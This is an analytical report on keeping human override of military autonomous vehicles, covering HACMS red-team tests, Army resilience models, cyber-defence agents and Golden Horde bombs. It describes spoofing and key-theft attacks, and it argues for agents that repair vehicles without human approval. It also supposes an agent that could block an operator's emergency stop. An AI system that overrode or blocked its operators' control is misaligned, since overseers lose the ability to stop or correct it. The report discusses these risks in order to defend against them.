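The whole design depends on the kernel enforcing these limits, so the kernel's developers formally verified it. They wrote an exact specification and a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that the code meets it. Unlike testing, which can only sample the possible cases, a proof covers all of them as long as its assumptions hold. Klein and colleagues describe proofs that no program can gain more authority than the original policy allows, or read or change another program's data without permission.

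Boeing's engineers did most of the redesign themselves, in four steps:

1. They ran the old mission software unchanged in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, on top of seL4. This added no security but made the next step possible.
2. They split the software between several partitions with narrow channels between them.
3. They rewrote the parts that handle communications, encryption and mission management in Ivory, a language that rules out common memory errors, and ran them directly on seL4. The camera software stayed on Linux in its own virtual machine.
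4. They worked out what an attacker could do from each partition.

### How a command reaches the controls

A ground operator's command arrives at a networking component as an encrypted packet. An authentication component decrypts it and checks that it is genuine. The next component checks the sender's authority, because the Little Bird uses a protocol that lets any compliant ground station control any compliant drone. A station entitled only to point the camera should not be able to change the route. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017) reports that a check on a model of the system showed that navigation commands get through only if the sender has the required level of authority. Another component then translates the command for the flight computer.

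The camera's partition can send data to the mission manager, which checks what it receives, but the partition has no direct channel to the flight computer.

An intruder in the networking component could alter packets or insert new ones, but these would fail authentication and so could not cause a false activation. The intruder could still block a genuine stop command by altering it, because the altered command would also fail authentication.

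For the quadcopter, the team also proved that any authenticated, well-formed message that reaches the aircraft will eventually affect the motors. That guarantee is weak for a stop command because it sets no time limit. For at least one type of message, the Little Bird model included a stronger guarantee that the aircraft would accept the message within a set time.

On test flights, a safety pilot in the Little Bird's cockpit could also disable the autonomy and fly by hand. This override needs no radio link, key or ground station. Whether it would work with a compromised flight computer depends on the wiring, since a switch that only sends the computer a command to disengage would fail if the computer did not carry it out. The pilot touched no controls during the February 2017 flight, so the attack did not test the override.

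### What the attackers achieved

The red team attacked again after each redesign, and from phase 2 on its attacks could also start from inside the vehicle. The table also lists the two final demonstrations.

| Test | What the attackers started with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original vehicles, 2013 | Documentation and source code | Serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle |
| Quadcopter, after phase 1 | The same, for a wireless attack | No way in after six weeks |
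| Quadcopter and Little Bird, after phase 2 | The same, plus full control of the Linux partition | No way out of the partition after six weeks |
| Little Bird in flight, February 2017 | A malicious USB device and malicious camera software | The aircraft contained both attacks |
| Quadcopter in flight, April 2017 | A way into the Linux partition over Wi-Fi | The camera software crashed, but the operator kept control |

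The phase 2 test is particularly useful because the red team started with administrator rights in the camera software, as if an earlier attack had succeeded. In a flight test on the quadcopter, the attackers destroyed the camera application without affecting any function the aircraft needed to fly. The Little Bird's safety pilot felt no difference in handling, so the redesign did not noticeably slow the helicopter's responses.

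In the February 2017 flight, the USB device represented equipment tampered with during maintenance. It released a virus meant to spread from the data-logging software to the rest of the mission computer and disable the camera. The malicious camera software represented an attack through a supplier. It tried to change the helicopter's waypoints to send it into simulated restricted airspace, which amounts to a false retask command. Both attacks were already inside the aircraft's defences before takeoff, and neither sent the helicopter off course.

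The quadcopter demonstration is better evidence about overrides, because the operator gave commands during the attack. Rockwell Collins compared two versions of the software. In the insecure version, the attackers got out of the Linux partition, found the encryption keys in memory and replaced them with their own, so they didn't have to break the encryption itself. The operator lost contact, and the attackers landed the drone in "hostile territory".

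In the secure version, the attackers saw only blank memory where the keys should have been. They then overloaded the Linux partition until it crashed, which also cut off their own access. The operator sent a command to restart the partition, had the camera software running again within seconds, and landed the drone in friendly territory.

Both demonstrations used attacks that the developers had prepared for, so the six-week assessments are stronger evidence. Air Force Magazine reports that DARPA also invited hackers at the DEF CON convention in August 2021 to break into the HACMS demonstration, and that none succeeded. This adds only a little evidence, because the convention was short and the best attackers may not have tried.

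### Flaws that the red team still found

Cofer and colleagues write that the red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft. In its final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the red team praised "revolutionary advances" in security but said that vulnerabilities remained in the finished systems. The accounts differ partly because Draper was judging whole vehicles, including aspects of communications security that the programme had decided early on to leave out.

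One remaining flaw, which scope does not explain, allowed an aircraft to violate its geofence, an automatic override meant to keep it inside a permitted area. Both aircraft had new high-assurance geofencing, and Fisher and colleagues report that neither malicious maintenance nor a malicious camera could push the Little Bird out of its zone. Draper attributes the violation to a specification that did not match what people intuitively wanted, so code that met the specification could still let an aircraft leave the permitted area.

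The ground vehicles had a similar problem. Carnegie Mellon University's *High-Assurance SPIRAL* (2017) describes a method for proving that a robot will not run into an obstacle, and a monitor that puts the robot into a fail-safe mode if its behaviour departs from the model. In a demonstration, the Landshark robot stopped safely in front of an obstacle. It also compared GPS with other sensors, such as wheel sensors, to detect spoofing. But Draper Laboratory found a way to make one of the programme's ground vehicles crash into obstacles because the model of its braking was poor.

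A small error in such a model can lead to a collision. A vehicle moving at speed *v* with deceleration *d* needs a distance of *v*²/2*d* to stop. At 10 metres per second, with an assumed deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, that is 10 metres. If the real deceleration is 4, the vehicle needs 12.5 metres, and it hits an obstacle 10 metres away at about 4.5 metres per second. The proof is still valid, but only for a vehicle with the deceleration used in the model.

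Draper also warned that non-specialist engineers may misunderstand what a tool guarantees and build an insecure system they believe is secure. False confidence in an override could encourage risk-taking, as it might with a destruct command for missiles.

### What the proof assumes

The programme assumed that the hardware was correct. A faulty or sabotaged processor could break the separation between partitions even if every line of seL4 were right. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019) also lists three gaps in the kernel proof: the kernel's start-up was not yet verified, the model of the memory hardware was abstract, and the proof did not rule out timing leaks, in which one program learns something from how long another takes.

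In 2018, the complete proof of seL4, down to the machine code, applied to the ARMv7 family of processors, but the Little Bird's original mission computer used an x86 processor. If the redesigned computer kept that processor, the helicopter flew with a version of seL4 that the complete proof did not cover.

The proof did not cover jamming, because the designers could require the aircraft to reject unauthorised commands but could not guarantee that authorised ones would arrive. They instead required the aircraft to carry out its lost-link fallback when the link fails, so the choice of fallback remains as important as it was for the RQ-170.

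Stolen keys are harder to deal with. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may order anything, including a crash, because they thought it would be a mistake to decide in advance what a legitimate user may do with a military drone. An attacker who uses stolen keys to impersonate that user therefore has the same power, and Cofer and colleagues see no straightforward remedy. Separation protects the keys on the aircraft but not the copies at the ground station.

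It also cannot protect the operator from deception, because an intruder in the camera's partition can still tamper with the video. In the insecure quadcopter demonstration, the attackers sent the operator a picture of a skull, which was obviously not the camera's view. A recording of an empty road would be far more dangerous, because the operator might believe it and see no reason to send a stop command. The override would then go unused even though it worked.

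Much of the Little Bird's software also remained unverified. The flight computer's hardware required VxWorks, a commercial operating system that had not been formally proved correct. Cofer and his co-authors considered this acceptable because the mission computer shielded the flight computer from the outside world. That shielding is a reasonable defense against a remote attacker, but it does not help if the flight computer has a bug or somebody tampers with it directly. Even on the mission computer, Ivory prevents memory errors but does not prove that a program behaves correctly. Klein and colleagues also say that the link between the proofs and the overall security analysis is informal.

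The tests show that an operator can keep control when an attacker has taken over one part of the mission computer. The operator's commands still depend on seL4, the authentication component and the flight computer, and the tests do not show what would happen if an attacker took over any of these.

### Cost and successors

The air team's work cost $18 million over four and a half years, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*. The team built on the existing seL4 kernel, which had taken two person-years to design and write and another eleven to prove correct. Its developers had spent nine more on improving their proof tools. The kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof about 480,000.

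At eleven person-years per 10,000 lines, proving the Little Bird's original 87,000 lines of mission software would take about 96 person-years, even if larger programs were no harder per line. This explains why the team verified the kernel and isolated the rest. Later projects can also reuse seL4 without repeating the proof, which makes its developers' claim that such systems can now cost less than traditional testing more plausible. A project that needs new kernel features would save less.

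HACMS led to further official interest. The John McCain National Defense Authorization Act required the Pentagon to study the programme's methods, according to Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale*. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering* (Cofer, 2022) describes CASE, a follow-on DARPA programme that developed tools for designing security into a system from the start and for isolating old software in virtual machines. Another DARPA programme, PROVERS, began in 2024 and was planned to last about three and a half years. It aims to make formal methods usable by ordinary software developers.

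DARPA says the HACMS tools have moved into parts of the US government and the defence and commercial industries. But a company can use seL4 or Ivory without separating the operator's commands from the payload the way the Little Bird team did, so the spread of the tools does not show how many vehicles in service have a protected override.

### Cutting the power instead

A hardwired cut-off is a much simpler way to keep an override independent of the computer. It is a switch or relay that breaks a circuit, such as the power supply to a motor, without going through the software. Engineers can inspect the wiring and test the relay thousands of times, and if the designers have kept the circuit separate, an intruder in the computer cannot block it.

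But a cut-off can only stop the machine. This is usually safe for a ground robot if its brakes engage when the power goes. A quadcopter without motor power falls, and a helicopter that loses its engine has to come down at once. On an armed aircraft it may be better to cut only the weapon's firing circuit, so that the aircraft can still fly home.

Distance is the other difficulty. A soldier can press a button on a robot a few metres away, but a drone 50 kilometres away needs a receiver to operate the switch. The designer then has to build in a way to authenticate the command, or a stray signal could trigger the switch, as happened to the Global Hawk.

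The quadcopter's override was somewhere between a cut-off and a protected command path. A separate hobby radio communicated directly with its flight computer, so the team could still fly it if the mission computer failed. The table compares the four kinds of override.

| Override | What it can do | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Ground operator's command | Retask the aircraft or order it to land | The radio link, keys, seL4, trusted components and flight computer |
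| Safety pilot | Take over | The pilot, the switch that disables the autonomy and the manual controls |
| Quadcopter's separate radio | Take over | The second radio link and the flight computer |
| Hardwired cut-off | Stop | The switch and wiring, plus a receiver if it is remote |

A cut-off is most valuable as a backup, because it need not share parts with the main override. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two overrides each fail 10% of the time. Both fail at once 1% of the time if their failures are independent, but about 5% of the time if half of each one's failures come from an attack on a computer they share. A cut-off can also stop the machine by mistake, so it is better suited to a ground robot that can safely wait to be restarted than to an aircraft over a town.

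## Restoring an attacked vehicle: the US Army's recovery experiments and defence agents

Containing an attack, as the Little Bird did, still leaves the vehicle with a broken part. In the quadcopter demonstration, the operator sent a command to restart the crashed software. An operator cannot do that if the enemy is jamming the link or the vehicle is keeping radio silence to avoid detection. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory have therefore studied how well a vehicle recovers without outside help and proposed an onboard software agent to carry out repairs. The agent could act faster than a person, but it would need powers that an intruder would also want.

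### Measuring recovery

Kott, Weisman and Vandekerckhove (2023), in *Mathematical Modeling of Cyber Resilience*, take the example of a military supply truck, possibly unmanned. Enemy malware has entered its CAN bus, the internal network that carries messages between the small computers controlling the engine, brakes and other parts. They use the term "bonware" for everything on board that resists or repairs the damage. This includes software that blocks suspicious messages, as well as physical features such as a cooling system that is slow to overheat even when malware falsifies its temperature readings. They leave out help from remote human defenders because they assume the truck is out of contact.

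The researchers first measure how much of the mission the truck has accomplished, such as the distance it has covered. Functionality, *F*, is the rate at which it accomplishes more, in this case its speed. They plot *F* over the mission and divide the area under the curve by the area for a normal mission, which gives a resilience score between 0 and 1. A truck that drives at full speed for 40 minutes of an hour-long mission and at half speed for 20 scores (40 + 10)/60, or about 0.83.

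The score makes vehicles easy to compare, but it can be the same for very different failures. A truck that runs at 75% of its speed for an hour and one that stops for 15 minutes of that hour both score 75%, though the second may be a stationary target for those 15 minutes. Kott and his co-authors similarly complain that the area shows little about the underlying processes.

Combining the scores for several objectives adds another problem. *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience* (Ellis, Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses a root mean square, which favours uneven results because it squares the scores before averaging them. For example, a truck with two equally important objectives, to keep driving and to obey its operator, would score 71% if it drove perfectly but ignored every command. A plain average would give 50%.

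### A model of damage and repair

To separate the attack from the defence, Kott and colleagues describe the change in functionality with one equation:

*dF/dt = B(F_N − F) − M·F*

*F_N* is normal functionality, *M* is the rate at which malware does damage, and *B* is the rate at which bonware restores lost functionality. Damage is proportional to the functionality that remains, so malware harms a healthy truck fastest. Repair is proportional to the functionality already lost, which means bonware works fastest on a badly damaged truck.

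If *M* and *B* stay constant, functionality settles where damage and repair balance:

*F = F_N·B/(M + B)*

The share of normal functionality lost at that point is *M*/(*M* + *B*). (The first paper prints the wrong denominator here, and *Quantitative Measurement of Cyber Resilience* (2023), which develops the same model, has it right.) If the bonware is only as strong as the malware, the truck ends up at half its normal functionality. The gap between current and final functionality shrinks in proportion to *e* to the power −(*M* + *B*)*t*, so stronger bonware also gets the truck to its final level sooner.

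Suppose *M* is 0.1 per minute and *B* is 0.3. The truck settles at 0.3/0.4, or 75% of normal. If *B* is only 0.05, it settles at 0.05/0.15, or 33%.

Slow human approval could easily cause a drop of that size. Kott and colleagues also built a random version of the model, in which attacks and repairs succeed only some of the time. In that version, a *B* of 0.3 can represent repairs that succeed in six minutes out of ten, each undoing half of the lost function on average. If the bonware had to wait for a person to approve each repair, and repairs then succeeded in only one minute out of ten, *B* would fall to 0.05, even though each successful repair would still undo half of the lost function on average.

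A single delay at the start does less harm. In the table, *M* is assumed to be 0.1 throughout a 30-minute mission, and *B* is assumed to be zero until someone approves the repairs and 0.3 afterwards.

| Wait for approval | Lowest function | Average over the mission |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 77% |
| 1 minute | 75% | 77% |
| 5 minutes | 61% | 74% |
| 10 minutes | 37% | 68% |
| Approval never arrives | 5% | 32% |

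Waiting one minute does almost no harm here because the attack is slow. If the malware worked ten times as fast, the same wait would leave the truck at 37% before repairs began. Whether there is time to ask a person therefore depends on *M*, which the defenders do not know when an attack starts.

### Simulated trucks with real control units

Ellis and colleagues needed many test runs, which would have been expensive with real trucks, so they connected a simulated vehicle to PASTA, a hardware security test bed from Toyota that contains the kind of electronic control units found in a car. The vehicle, modelled loosely on the Army's Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, drove through a landscape built in Unity, a video game engine. The course covered about 151 kilometres of roads, rough ground and hills, with a target speed of 60 km/h on flat road and 40 km/h elsewhere.

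When the simulated driver pressed the accelerator, a message went to the control units, and their reply set the simulated engine's throttle, so an attack on a control unit would change how the vehicle drove. A third program, the Army's Active Defense Framework, translated the messages and could also block, alter or forge them.

In the first case study, the attack left the engine's cooling fan stuck on. The fan takes about 50 horsepower, which cuts the torque available to the wheels by roughly a quarter. The researchers simulated the malware's effect on a software fan controller instead of using real malware. The bonware monitored the coolant temperature, waited to be sure that the anomaly persisted, and then re-flashed the controller by replacing its stored program, which took the controller offline for 20 seconds.

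The researchers ran the attack at two different times in an 800-second mission and fitted the model to the vehicle's fuel efficiency.

| | Early attack | Late attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack starts | 283 s | 619 s |
| Damage begins to show | 307 s | 669 s |
| Repair takes over | 408 s | 774 s |
| *M*, per second | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| *B*, per second | 0.048 | 0.046 |
| Fuel efficiency lost over the affected period | 10.76% | 11.42% |

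At these rates, the malware would halve the truck's functionality about every 87 seconds, and the repair would halve the remaining loss about every 14 seconds. The two runs gave nearly the same *M* and *B*, as a useful measurement should when only the timing changes. But this was a fairly easy test, because both runs had the same vehicle, attack and remedy.

The fitted values are also unreliable outside the period they were fitted to. Before the repair, the fit sets *B* to zero, so functionality would eventually fall to zero if the repair were delayed. A fan stuck on cannot cause that, because it wastes only a limited amount of power. The fit also assumes that the damage stops once the repair begins. If the intruder could keep reinfecting the controller at the same rate, the truck would settle at about 86% of normal instead of recovering fully.

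*Quantitative Measurement of Cyber Resilience* reports a larger experiment, again with simulated trucks wired to real control units. It tests re-flashing and a backup engine controller as defences against three simulated attacks. The team ran each condition 30 times, and each panel of the results draws on 1,200 runs. With so many runs, it is much less likely that a single hill or gear change produced the curves. The repetition cannot show whether a real truck would behave like the simulated one, and Ellis and colleagues left tests on an actual military vehicle for later.

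More runs may not settle the values of *M* and *B* either. In *Piecewise Linear and Stochastic Models for the Analysis of Cyber Resilience*, Weisman, Kott and Vandekerckhove (2023) generated artificial data from values they had chosen, then tried to recover those values from the average of ten runs. The true repair rate started at 0.30, but they estimated it at 0.54. The estimated curve still followed the data well, because a strong attack met by a strong defence can produce much the same curve as a weaker attack met by a weaker defence. An army that bought the truck with the highest estimated *B* might therefore be basing its choice on an artefact of the fitting. The area under the curve is a crude measure, but it avoids this problem because it does not depend on separating the two rates.

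For human control, the model's most serious omission is the possibility that bonware does harm. Kott and colleagues assume that *B* is never negative, and that functionality always lies between zero and normal. The later experiment likewise excludes defences that do damage. It also excludes vehicles that an attacker has turned against their own goals, such as a hijacked truck driving quickly towards the enemy, which would still score well on speed.

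*Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), which develops a measure for computer networks, describes a simulated-truck study, apparently the Army's, as one of very few experiments on the subject. *A Mission-Centric Cyber-Resilience Benchmark for Silent-Watch Operation of Electrified Ground-Platform Power Architectures* (2026) proposes a test for another military task, silent watch, in which a parked vehicle runs its equipment on battery power. The test compares normal, attacked and defended cases on five measures tied to the mission. One attack falsifies the battery's reported charge, and the benchmark examines how the damage varies with how well the attack avoids detection. These measures suit silent watch better than speed or fuel efficiency would, because a vehicle that runs out of power early has failed at its task even if all its computers are working.

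### Drones that recover from false sensor readings

A truck with a stuck fan can keep operating while its software diagnoses the fault, but a drone whose gyroscope gives false readings may hit the ground within seconds, so it has to recover before diagnosing the cause.

*SpecGuard* (2024) divides earlier recovery methods into two groups. Some estimate the correct sensor readings and feed them to the normal flight controller. Others correct the motor commands, for example by using a model of the drone's motion to steer it towards where it should be. To show the weakness of such methods, the researchers equipped a drone with one called fault-tolerant control and attacked it ten seconds into a mission. They falsified its GPS in one experiment and its gyroscope in another, which sent it into a nosedive.

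Earlier methods of this kind prevent crashes, but in these experiments the drone broke its mission specifications, the limits it must respect in flight, while it recovered. A drone that breaks these limits can endanger people or itself without crashing. The recovery rate therefore depends on how an experiment defines success. If 95 drones out of 100 stay in the air but 20 of those leave their permitted area, the rate is 95% if success means only avoiding a crash, and 75% if it also means staying within the permitted area. The second definition is clearly the right one for an armed drone.

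Recovery also depends on correctly identifying the compromised sensor, because a drone that discards a healthy sensor and keeps the compromised one helps the attacker. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) takes this approach.

Drones in a group can detect false satellite signals by checking whether their reported positions match the measured distances between them, but a careful spoofer can defeat this check by shifting every drone's position by the same amount. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) studies this attack and a defence in which a few "anchor" drones have another way to determine their true position. The rest measure their distances from one another and use them to work out their own positions.

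In simulations that ran real autopilot software, the false positions drifted by up to one centimetre per second, or four metres over 400 seconds. Over ten runs at each rate of drift, the defence held errors to about 0.45 metres for the anchors and 0.56 metres for the other drones, which had no independent reference of their own. In a separate test with eight vehicles, it cut the error from 10.1 metres to 0.39 metres.

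This trust can also spread false information. When a quarter of the participants reported false data, the error was only 0.31 metres, but it rose to 2.27 metres when half did. All these figures come from simulation, and position error does not measure whether the drones still obeyed their operators. But the results suggest a cheaper way to protect a group than fitting every drone with an expensive navigation system, provided the enemy cannot corrupt the anchors.

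### A defence agent that lives on the vehicle

The bonware on the simulated truck watched for one kind of trouble and applied one known remedy. An autonomous intelligent cyber-defence agent (AICA) would have to deal with attacks that its designers had not listed. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (2018) describes a NATO research group's proposed design for such an agent. AFCEA's *Army Gears Up To Battle for Cyber Resilience* reports that the Army Research Laboratory is also working on autonomous agents for its networks.

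Applied to the stuck fan, the agent's main cycle would go roughly like this:

1. **Sensing.** The agent collects data from the vehicle and from itself and compares them with its model of the world. It notices that the engine is cold and the fan is still running.
2. **Planning.** It draws up one or more possible responses from a stored repertoire, such as ignoring the fan controller's messages or re-flashing it. It predicts the effects, and a separate component called the action selector chooses between them.
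3. **Action.** It carries out the chosen steps in order and reports whether each one worked. If a step fails, it records why.

The agent would also learn from experience and exchange information with other agents when possible. *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (2019) considers two arrangements. In one, a single agent performs every function on its own vehicle and contacts other agents when it can. In the other, each agent specialises in one function, such as sensing or planning. The single agent seems better for a vehicle that may lose its link, since a planning agent is useless if it cannot receive data from the sensing agent.

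*Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture. Release 2.0* (2018) lists five types of action for the agent: administering the device, adjusting its antivirus software, checking that files are intact, taking active defensive measures, and standing in for a legitimate service. It gives deleting a file as an example of a step that might fail. These powers are much like those of a human system administrator, and far broader than re-flashing a fan. The truck experiments are therefore evidence that automatic repair can work, but they provide little evidence that such an agent would choose its repairs well.

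### The case for acting without approval

Kott and Linkov (2021) argue in *To Improve Cyber Resilience, Measure It* that waiting for a human response team "will not do", because some attacks call for a response within seconds or less. The model supports their argument for fast attacks. If malware halves a vehicle's functionality every ten seconds, a person who needs half a minute to read an alert is too slow, because only an eighth of the functionality would be left by then.

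Communications are the other reason to let an agent take some actions without human approval. Jamming would disable an agent that needs approval for everything, just as it would a weapon with the same restriction. On a truck under radio silence, the agent would have to leave the malware alone or give away the truck's position by requesting approval. A force with hundreds of vehicles would also need a great many experts on call at once, because a widespread attack would keep all of them busy.

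However, the agent can itself do damage, and its designers ask how to prevent this. Deleting a file that looks like malware may remove something the brakes need. Even a correct repair can do harm if it takes a control unit offline while the vehicle is moving. Re-flashing the fan controller took 20 seconds, during which a vehicle at 40 km/h travels about 220 metres. An outage that long hardly matters for a fan, but it could be dangerous for the steering.

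The Army's equation can give a rough estimate of how much harm from an agent is tolerable, if one drops the assumption that bonware never does any. Suppose that on every mission the agent repairs at a rate of 0.3 per minute, but its mistakes do damage at a rate of 0.1. On a long mission without an attack, the truck settles at 75% of normal instead of the 100% it would have with no agent. Under an attack with *M* = 0.1, it settles at 60%, whereas without the agent it would eventually stop. The agent is then worth carrying only if enemies attack on more than about 29% of missions. If its mistakes do a tenth as much damage, the threshold falls to about 4%. The mistakes of an agent for a truck on a home base, where attacks are rare, must therefore do far less damage than those of an agent for the front.

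### If the enemy controls the agent

An intruder who took over the agent would gain its permissions, including permission to change the other software on the vehicle. The intruder could then use the agent to delete the real defences, report that all was well, and re-flash each controller with a program of their choice. Confining each program to its own partition, as on the Little Bird, would protect the agent's code from the rest of the computer. But it could not restrict the agent very tightly, because the agent needs access to the other parts to repair them.

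An intruder may not need to break in, because false readings could cause an uncompromised agent to attack its own vehicle, just as false GPS signals caused the White Sands drone's autopilot to descend. If an enemy could trigger a 20-second re-flash once a minute, the controller would be offline a third of the time. This would effectively be a false activation, and the agent's authentication would not prevent it, because nobody has forged a command. A longer observation period would filter out some of these tricks, but it would also give real malware more time.

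Learning adds a slower version of the same danger, because an enemy who staged harmless anomalies for several weeks might teach the agent to ignore them. Freezing what the agent has learned before each mission, and letting engineers inspect any changes afterwards, would remove much of this risk. But freezing would also stop the agent from adapting to a new attack during a mission.

### Where a human veto could sit

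A person could fit naturally into the agent's design between the planner that proposes actions and the component that carries them out. The University of Michigan's *Enhancing Fault Tolerance and Resilience in Autonomous Ground Vehicles*, a research project with the Army that began in 2025, is based on the need to show human operators threat alerts, the vehicle's status and the available countermeasures. An operator with that information could approve or veto each proposed action. People can also set limits before the mission or reverse actions the agent has taken.

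| Human control | If the link is cut | What it fails to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the agent's repertoire before the mission | Still works | Harmful use of a permitted action |
| Approval before each action | The agent waits | Damage by malware during the wait |
| Veto within a time limit | The agent acts when time runs out | A harmful action while the enemy is jamming |
| Reversal afterwards | Impossible until the link returns | Harm already done |

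A veto may add less delay than it first appears. In the case study, about 100 seconds passed between the first visible damage and the start of recovery, and re-flashing took only 20 of them. The bonware spent much of the rest confirming that the problem was real. If it had alerted an operator at the first sign of trouble, the operator could have objected during that time without delaying the repair.

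As with a lost-link fallback, the choice should depend mainly on whether the action can be undone. Blocking a suspicious message for a few seconds is easy to reverse, so the agent could do it at once and report it. The agent could re-flash a fan controller after a short veto period. It should need approval to wipe the navigation software or take any action that affects the weapons, even if the link is down and the vehicle has to stop and wait. Some vehicles will then sit disabled when an unsupervised agent might have saved them. An army may accept this more readily for a supply truck than for one carrying wounded soldiers.

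Whatever the division, the operator also needs a way to switch off the agent, and that command should not pass through the agent. An emergency stop is rare and suddenly changes the vehicle's behaviour, so an agent trained on normal traffic might well classify it as an attack and block it, whereas a hardwired cut-off would still stop the truck.

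## Giving a robot a new task: Golden Horde and adaptation between engagements

When damaged vehicles can't be repaired, or would take too long to fix, a force can still finish the job if other robots can take over their work. This dynamic repurposing reduces what the force loses when an enemy jams, destroys or compromises some of its machines. The US Air Force tested a version in its Golden Horde programme in 2020 and 2021, in which bombs chose between targets after release. Armies can also repurpose robots between engagements. An enemy who gained access to the channels that carry new targets and software could aim a weapon at a new victim or alter a whole fleet.

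### What a force gains when robots swap roles

*Agility, Automation, and Autonomy* (Alberts, 2017) measures agility as the fraction of possible missions and circumstances in which a force can still meet its minimum requirements. Speed helps, but a force that reacts quickly and still fails does not count as agile.

An example with invented numbers shows how swapping roles raises that fraction. A commander sends out four identical drones. One hovers over a ridge to relay radio signals, and the others watch three roads that the commander values at 5, 3 and 2 points. Without the relay, no pictures arrive, so the score is zero. If the drones can swap roles, the survivors fill the relay post first and then watch the most valuable roads. The table averages the scores over every combination of losses.

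| Drones lost | Score with fixed roles | Score if survivors swap roles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| One | 5 | 8 |
| Two | 1.7 | 5 |
| Three | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the commander needs at least 5 points. There are 11 ways to lose up to two of the four drones, counting the case with no losses. The team with fixed roles reaches that score in 5 of these cases, and the team that swaps roles reaches it in all 11.

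Swapping roles takes time, which reduces the gain. If the relay drone goes down halfway through a one-hour mission and its replacement needs five minutes to get into position, the team achieves 83% of what it would have achieved without the loss, compared with 50% if roles are fixed. To be interchangeable, each drone must also carry both a camera and a relay radio, which adds weight and cost.

The commander may not be able to order the swap, because the lost drone was relaying the commands. The drones then need either a second link or rules, written beforehand, for reassigning themselves. Alberts treats this as a question of decision rights, meaning which decisions a person or machine may make. An override can change those rights during a mission. For example, the commander could let the drones choose their own roads and then withdraw that freedom when friendly troops approach one of those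 roads. But Alberts notes that redirecting machines requires almost continuous monitoring and communication, and jamming interrupts both.

The main argument for letting machines reassign themselves is speed. Kott and Alberts (2017), in *How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?*, argue that agility comes from control, the repeated adjustment of actions as a situation changes. People adjust slowly when they have too much information, dislike reversing an earlier decision or have to wait for a superior's approval. Kott and Alberts forecast, without experimental results, that machines will do better on all these counts, but that the machines' speed will also make it hard for people to understand and trust what they are doing.

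Alberts reports experiments by a NATO research group on different ways of commanding a force. Forces that shared information and decision rights more widely succeeded in a greater range of circumstances. A force that could use two well-chosen ways of commanding did almost as well as one with three or more. The experiments concerned military organisations rather than teams of robots, so they support the general idea of sharing out decisions more than they support any particular design.

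Kott, Swami and West (2016), in *The Internet of Battle Things*, imagine the same problem on a far larger scale, with perhaps a million connected devices per square kilometre of a large city. No staff could reassign so many by hand, so the network would have to reorganise itself with almost no human help. The number of devices would also make security easier in one respect, because the force could disconnect any device it suspected an enemy had compromised. If the whole network collapsed or became untrustworthy, it should still offer a "get me home" capability, a limited service that lets operations continue.

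A force with a million sensors can disconnect a suspect with little loss, but a team of four drones loses a quarter of its members each time. Disconnecting suspects also means that a report of a loss can have the same effect as a command. If an intruder convinced the team in the example that two healthy drones were compromised, the others would disconnect them and the score would fall from 10 to 5, although nobody had forged an order. The team could require a second drone to confirm each report, but this would slow its response to genuine losses.

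### The Golden Horde tests

The Small Diameter Bomb is a 250-pound glide bomb that normally flies to coordinates loaded before its release. For Golden Horde, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and its contractors added a radio, a processor and a seeker that could detect GPS jammers. *Golden Horde Program drops 1st Collaborative Small Diameter Bombs* (McRell, 2021) reports that the radios formed a mesh network, in which each device can pass on messages from the others. The bombs used this network to share what they had detected, divide up the targets and coordinate their arrival times.

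People limited these choices before release. AFRL's *Golden Horde Colosseum* calls the weapons semi-autonomous because they could engage only targets or groups of targets that a human operator had selected during mission planning. Rules of engagement, also loaded beforehand, specified what the bombs were allowed to do and what should happen if they found no acceptable option. Within those rules, the bombs used "play calling", a term borrowed from American football. They carried a playbook of approved plays, which are coordinated behaviours that the group can switch on or off when certain conditions are met.

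In the first test, an F-16 released two bombs over White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. AFRL (2021) dates the drop to 15 December 2020, and McRell to 13 December. The bombs established communication with each other and detected a GPS jammer, but under their rules the jammer was not the most important target. They then identified the two highest-priority targets. However, because of an "improper weapon software load", the new guidance commands never reached the bombs' navigation system, and both bombs hit a preset fail-safe location.

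The fail-safe worked as intended. On a test range, somebody can make sure the chosen spot is empty, but in a war, planners would have to choose a spot that will still be empty when the bomb arrives. A glide bomb cannot circle indefinitely or fly home. The fault lay inside the bombs, between the software that chose targets and the software that steered, so an operator following their radio messages might have believed they were heading for the new targets.

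AFRL fixed the fault and checked the new software in simulations connected to real hardware. AFRL (2021) reported that on 19 February 2021, four bombs identified a target that appeared during the test, divided several targets among themselves and struck at coordinated times.

The final test, on 25 May 2021, came closest to a human override. Two F-16s released six bombs, which formed a network with each other and a ground station. The station then sent them a command to retask to a new high-priority target. AFRL (2021) says the flight met its objectives, which also included two bombs hitting one target at the same time.

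These tests are decent evidence that a small group of bombs can accept a new target in flight and divide up the work. But they involved only 12 bombs in three drops, and AFRL did not give miss distances. It also did not mention any bombs being lost on the way, or any attempt to jam their radios or send them a false target. The tests are therefore weak evidence that retasking would work against an enemy trying to disrupt it.

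The Air Force did not field the modified bomb, and AFRL had said after the first drop that it did not intend to. As Breaking Defense's *AFRL’s Golden Horde To Test Swarming Munitions In Digital ‘Colosseum’* reported, the laboratory cancelled planned flights with a decoy missile and a final test combining both weapons. It moved the work to the Colosseum, a simulated environment where companies could test their software on virtual copies of weapons. In November 2022, Kristen Baldwin, an Air Force official, said at an online event that Golden Horde was coming to an end. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that it would contribute to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. DefenseScoop's *AFRL’s Skyborg program gearing up for final software demonstration* linked only a sister programme, Skyborg, to those aircraft and said that Golden Horde would wind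 down in 2023.

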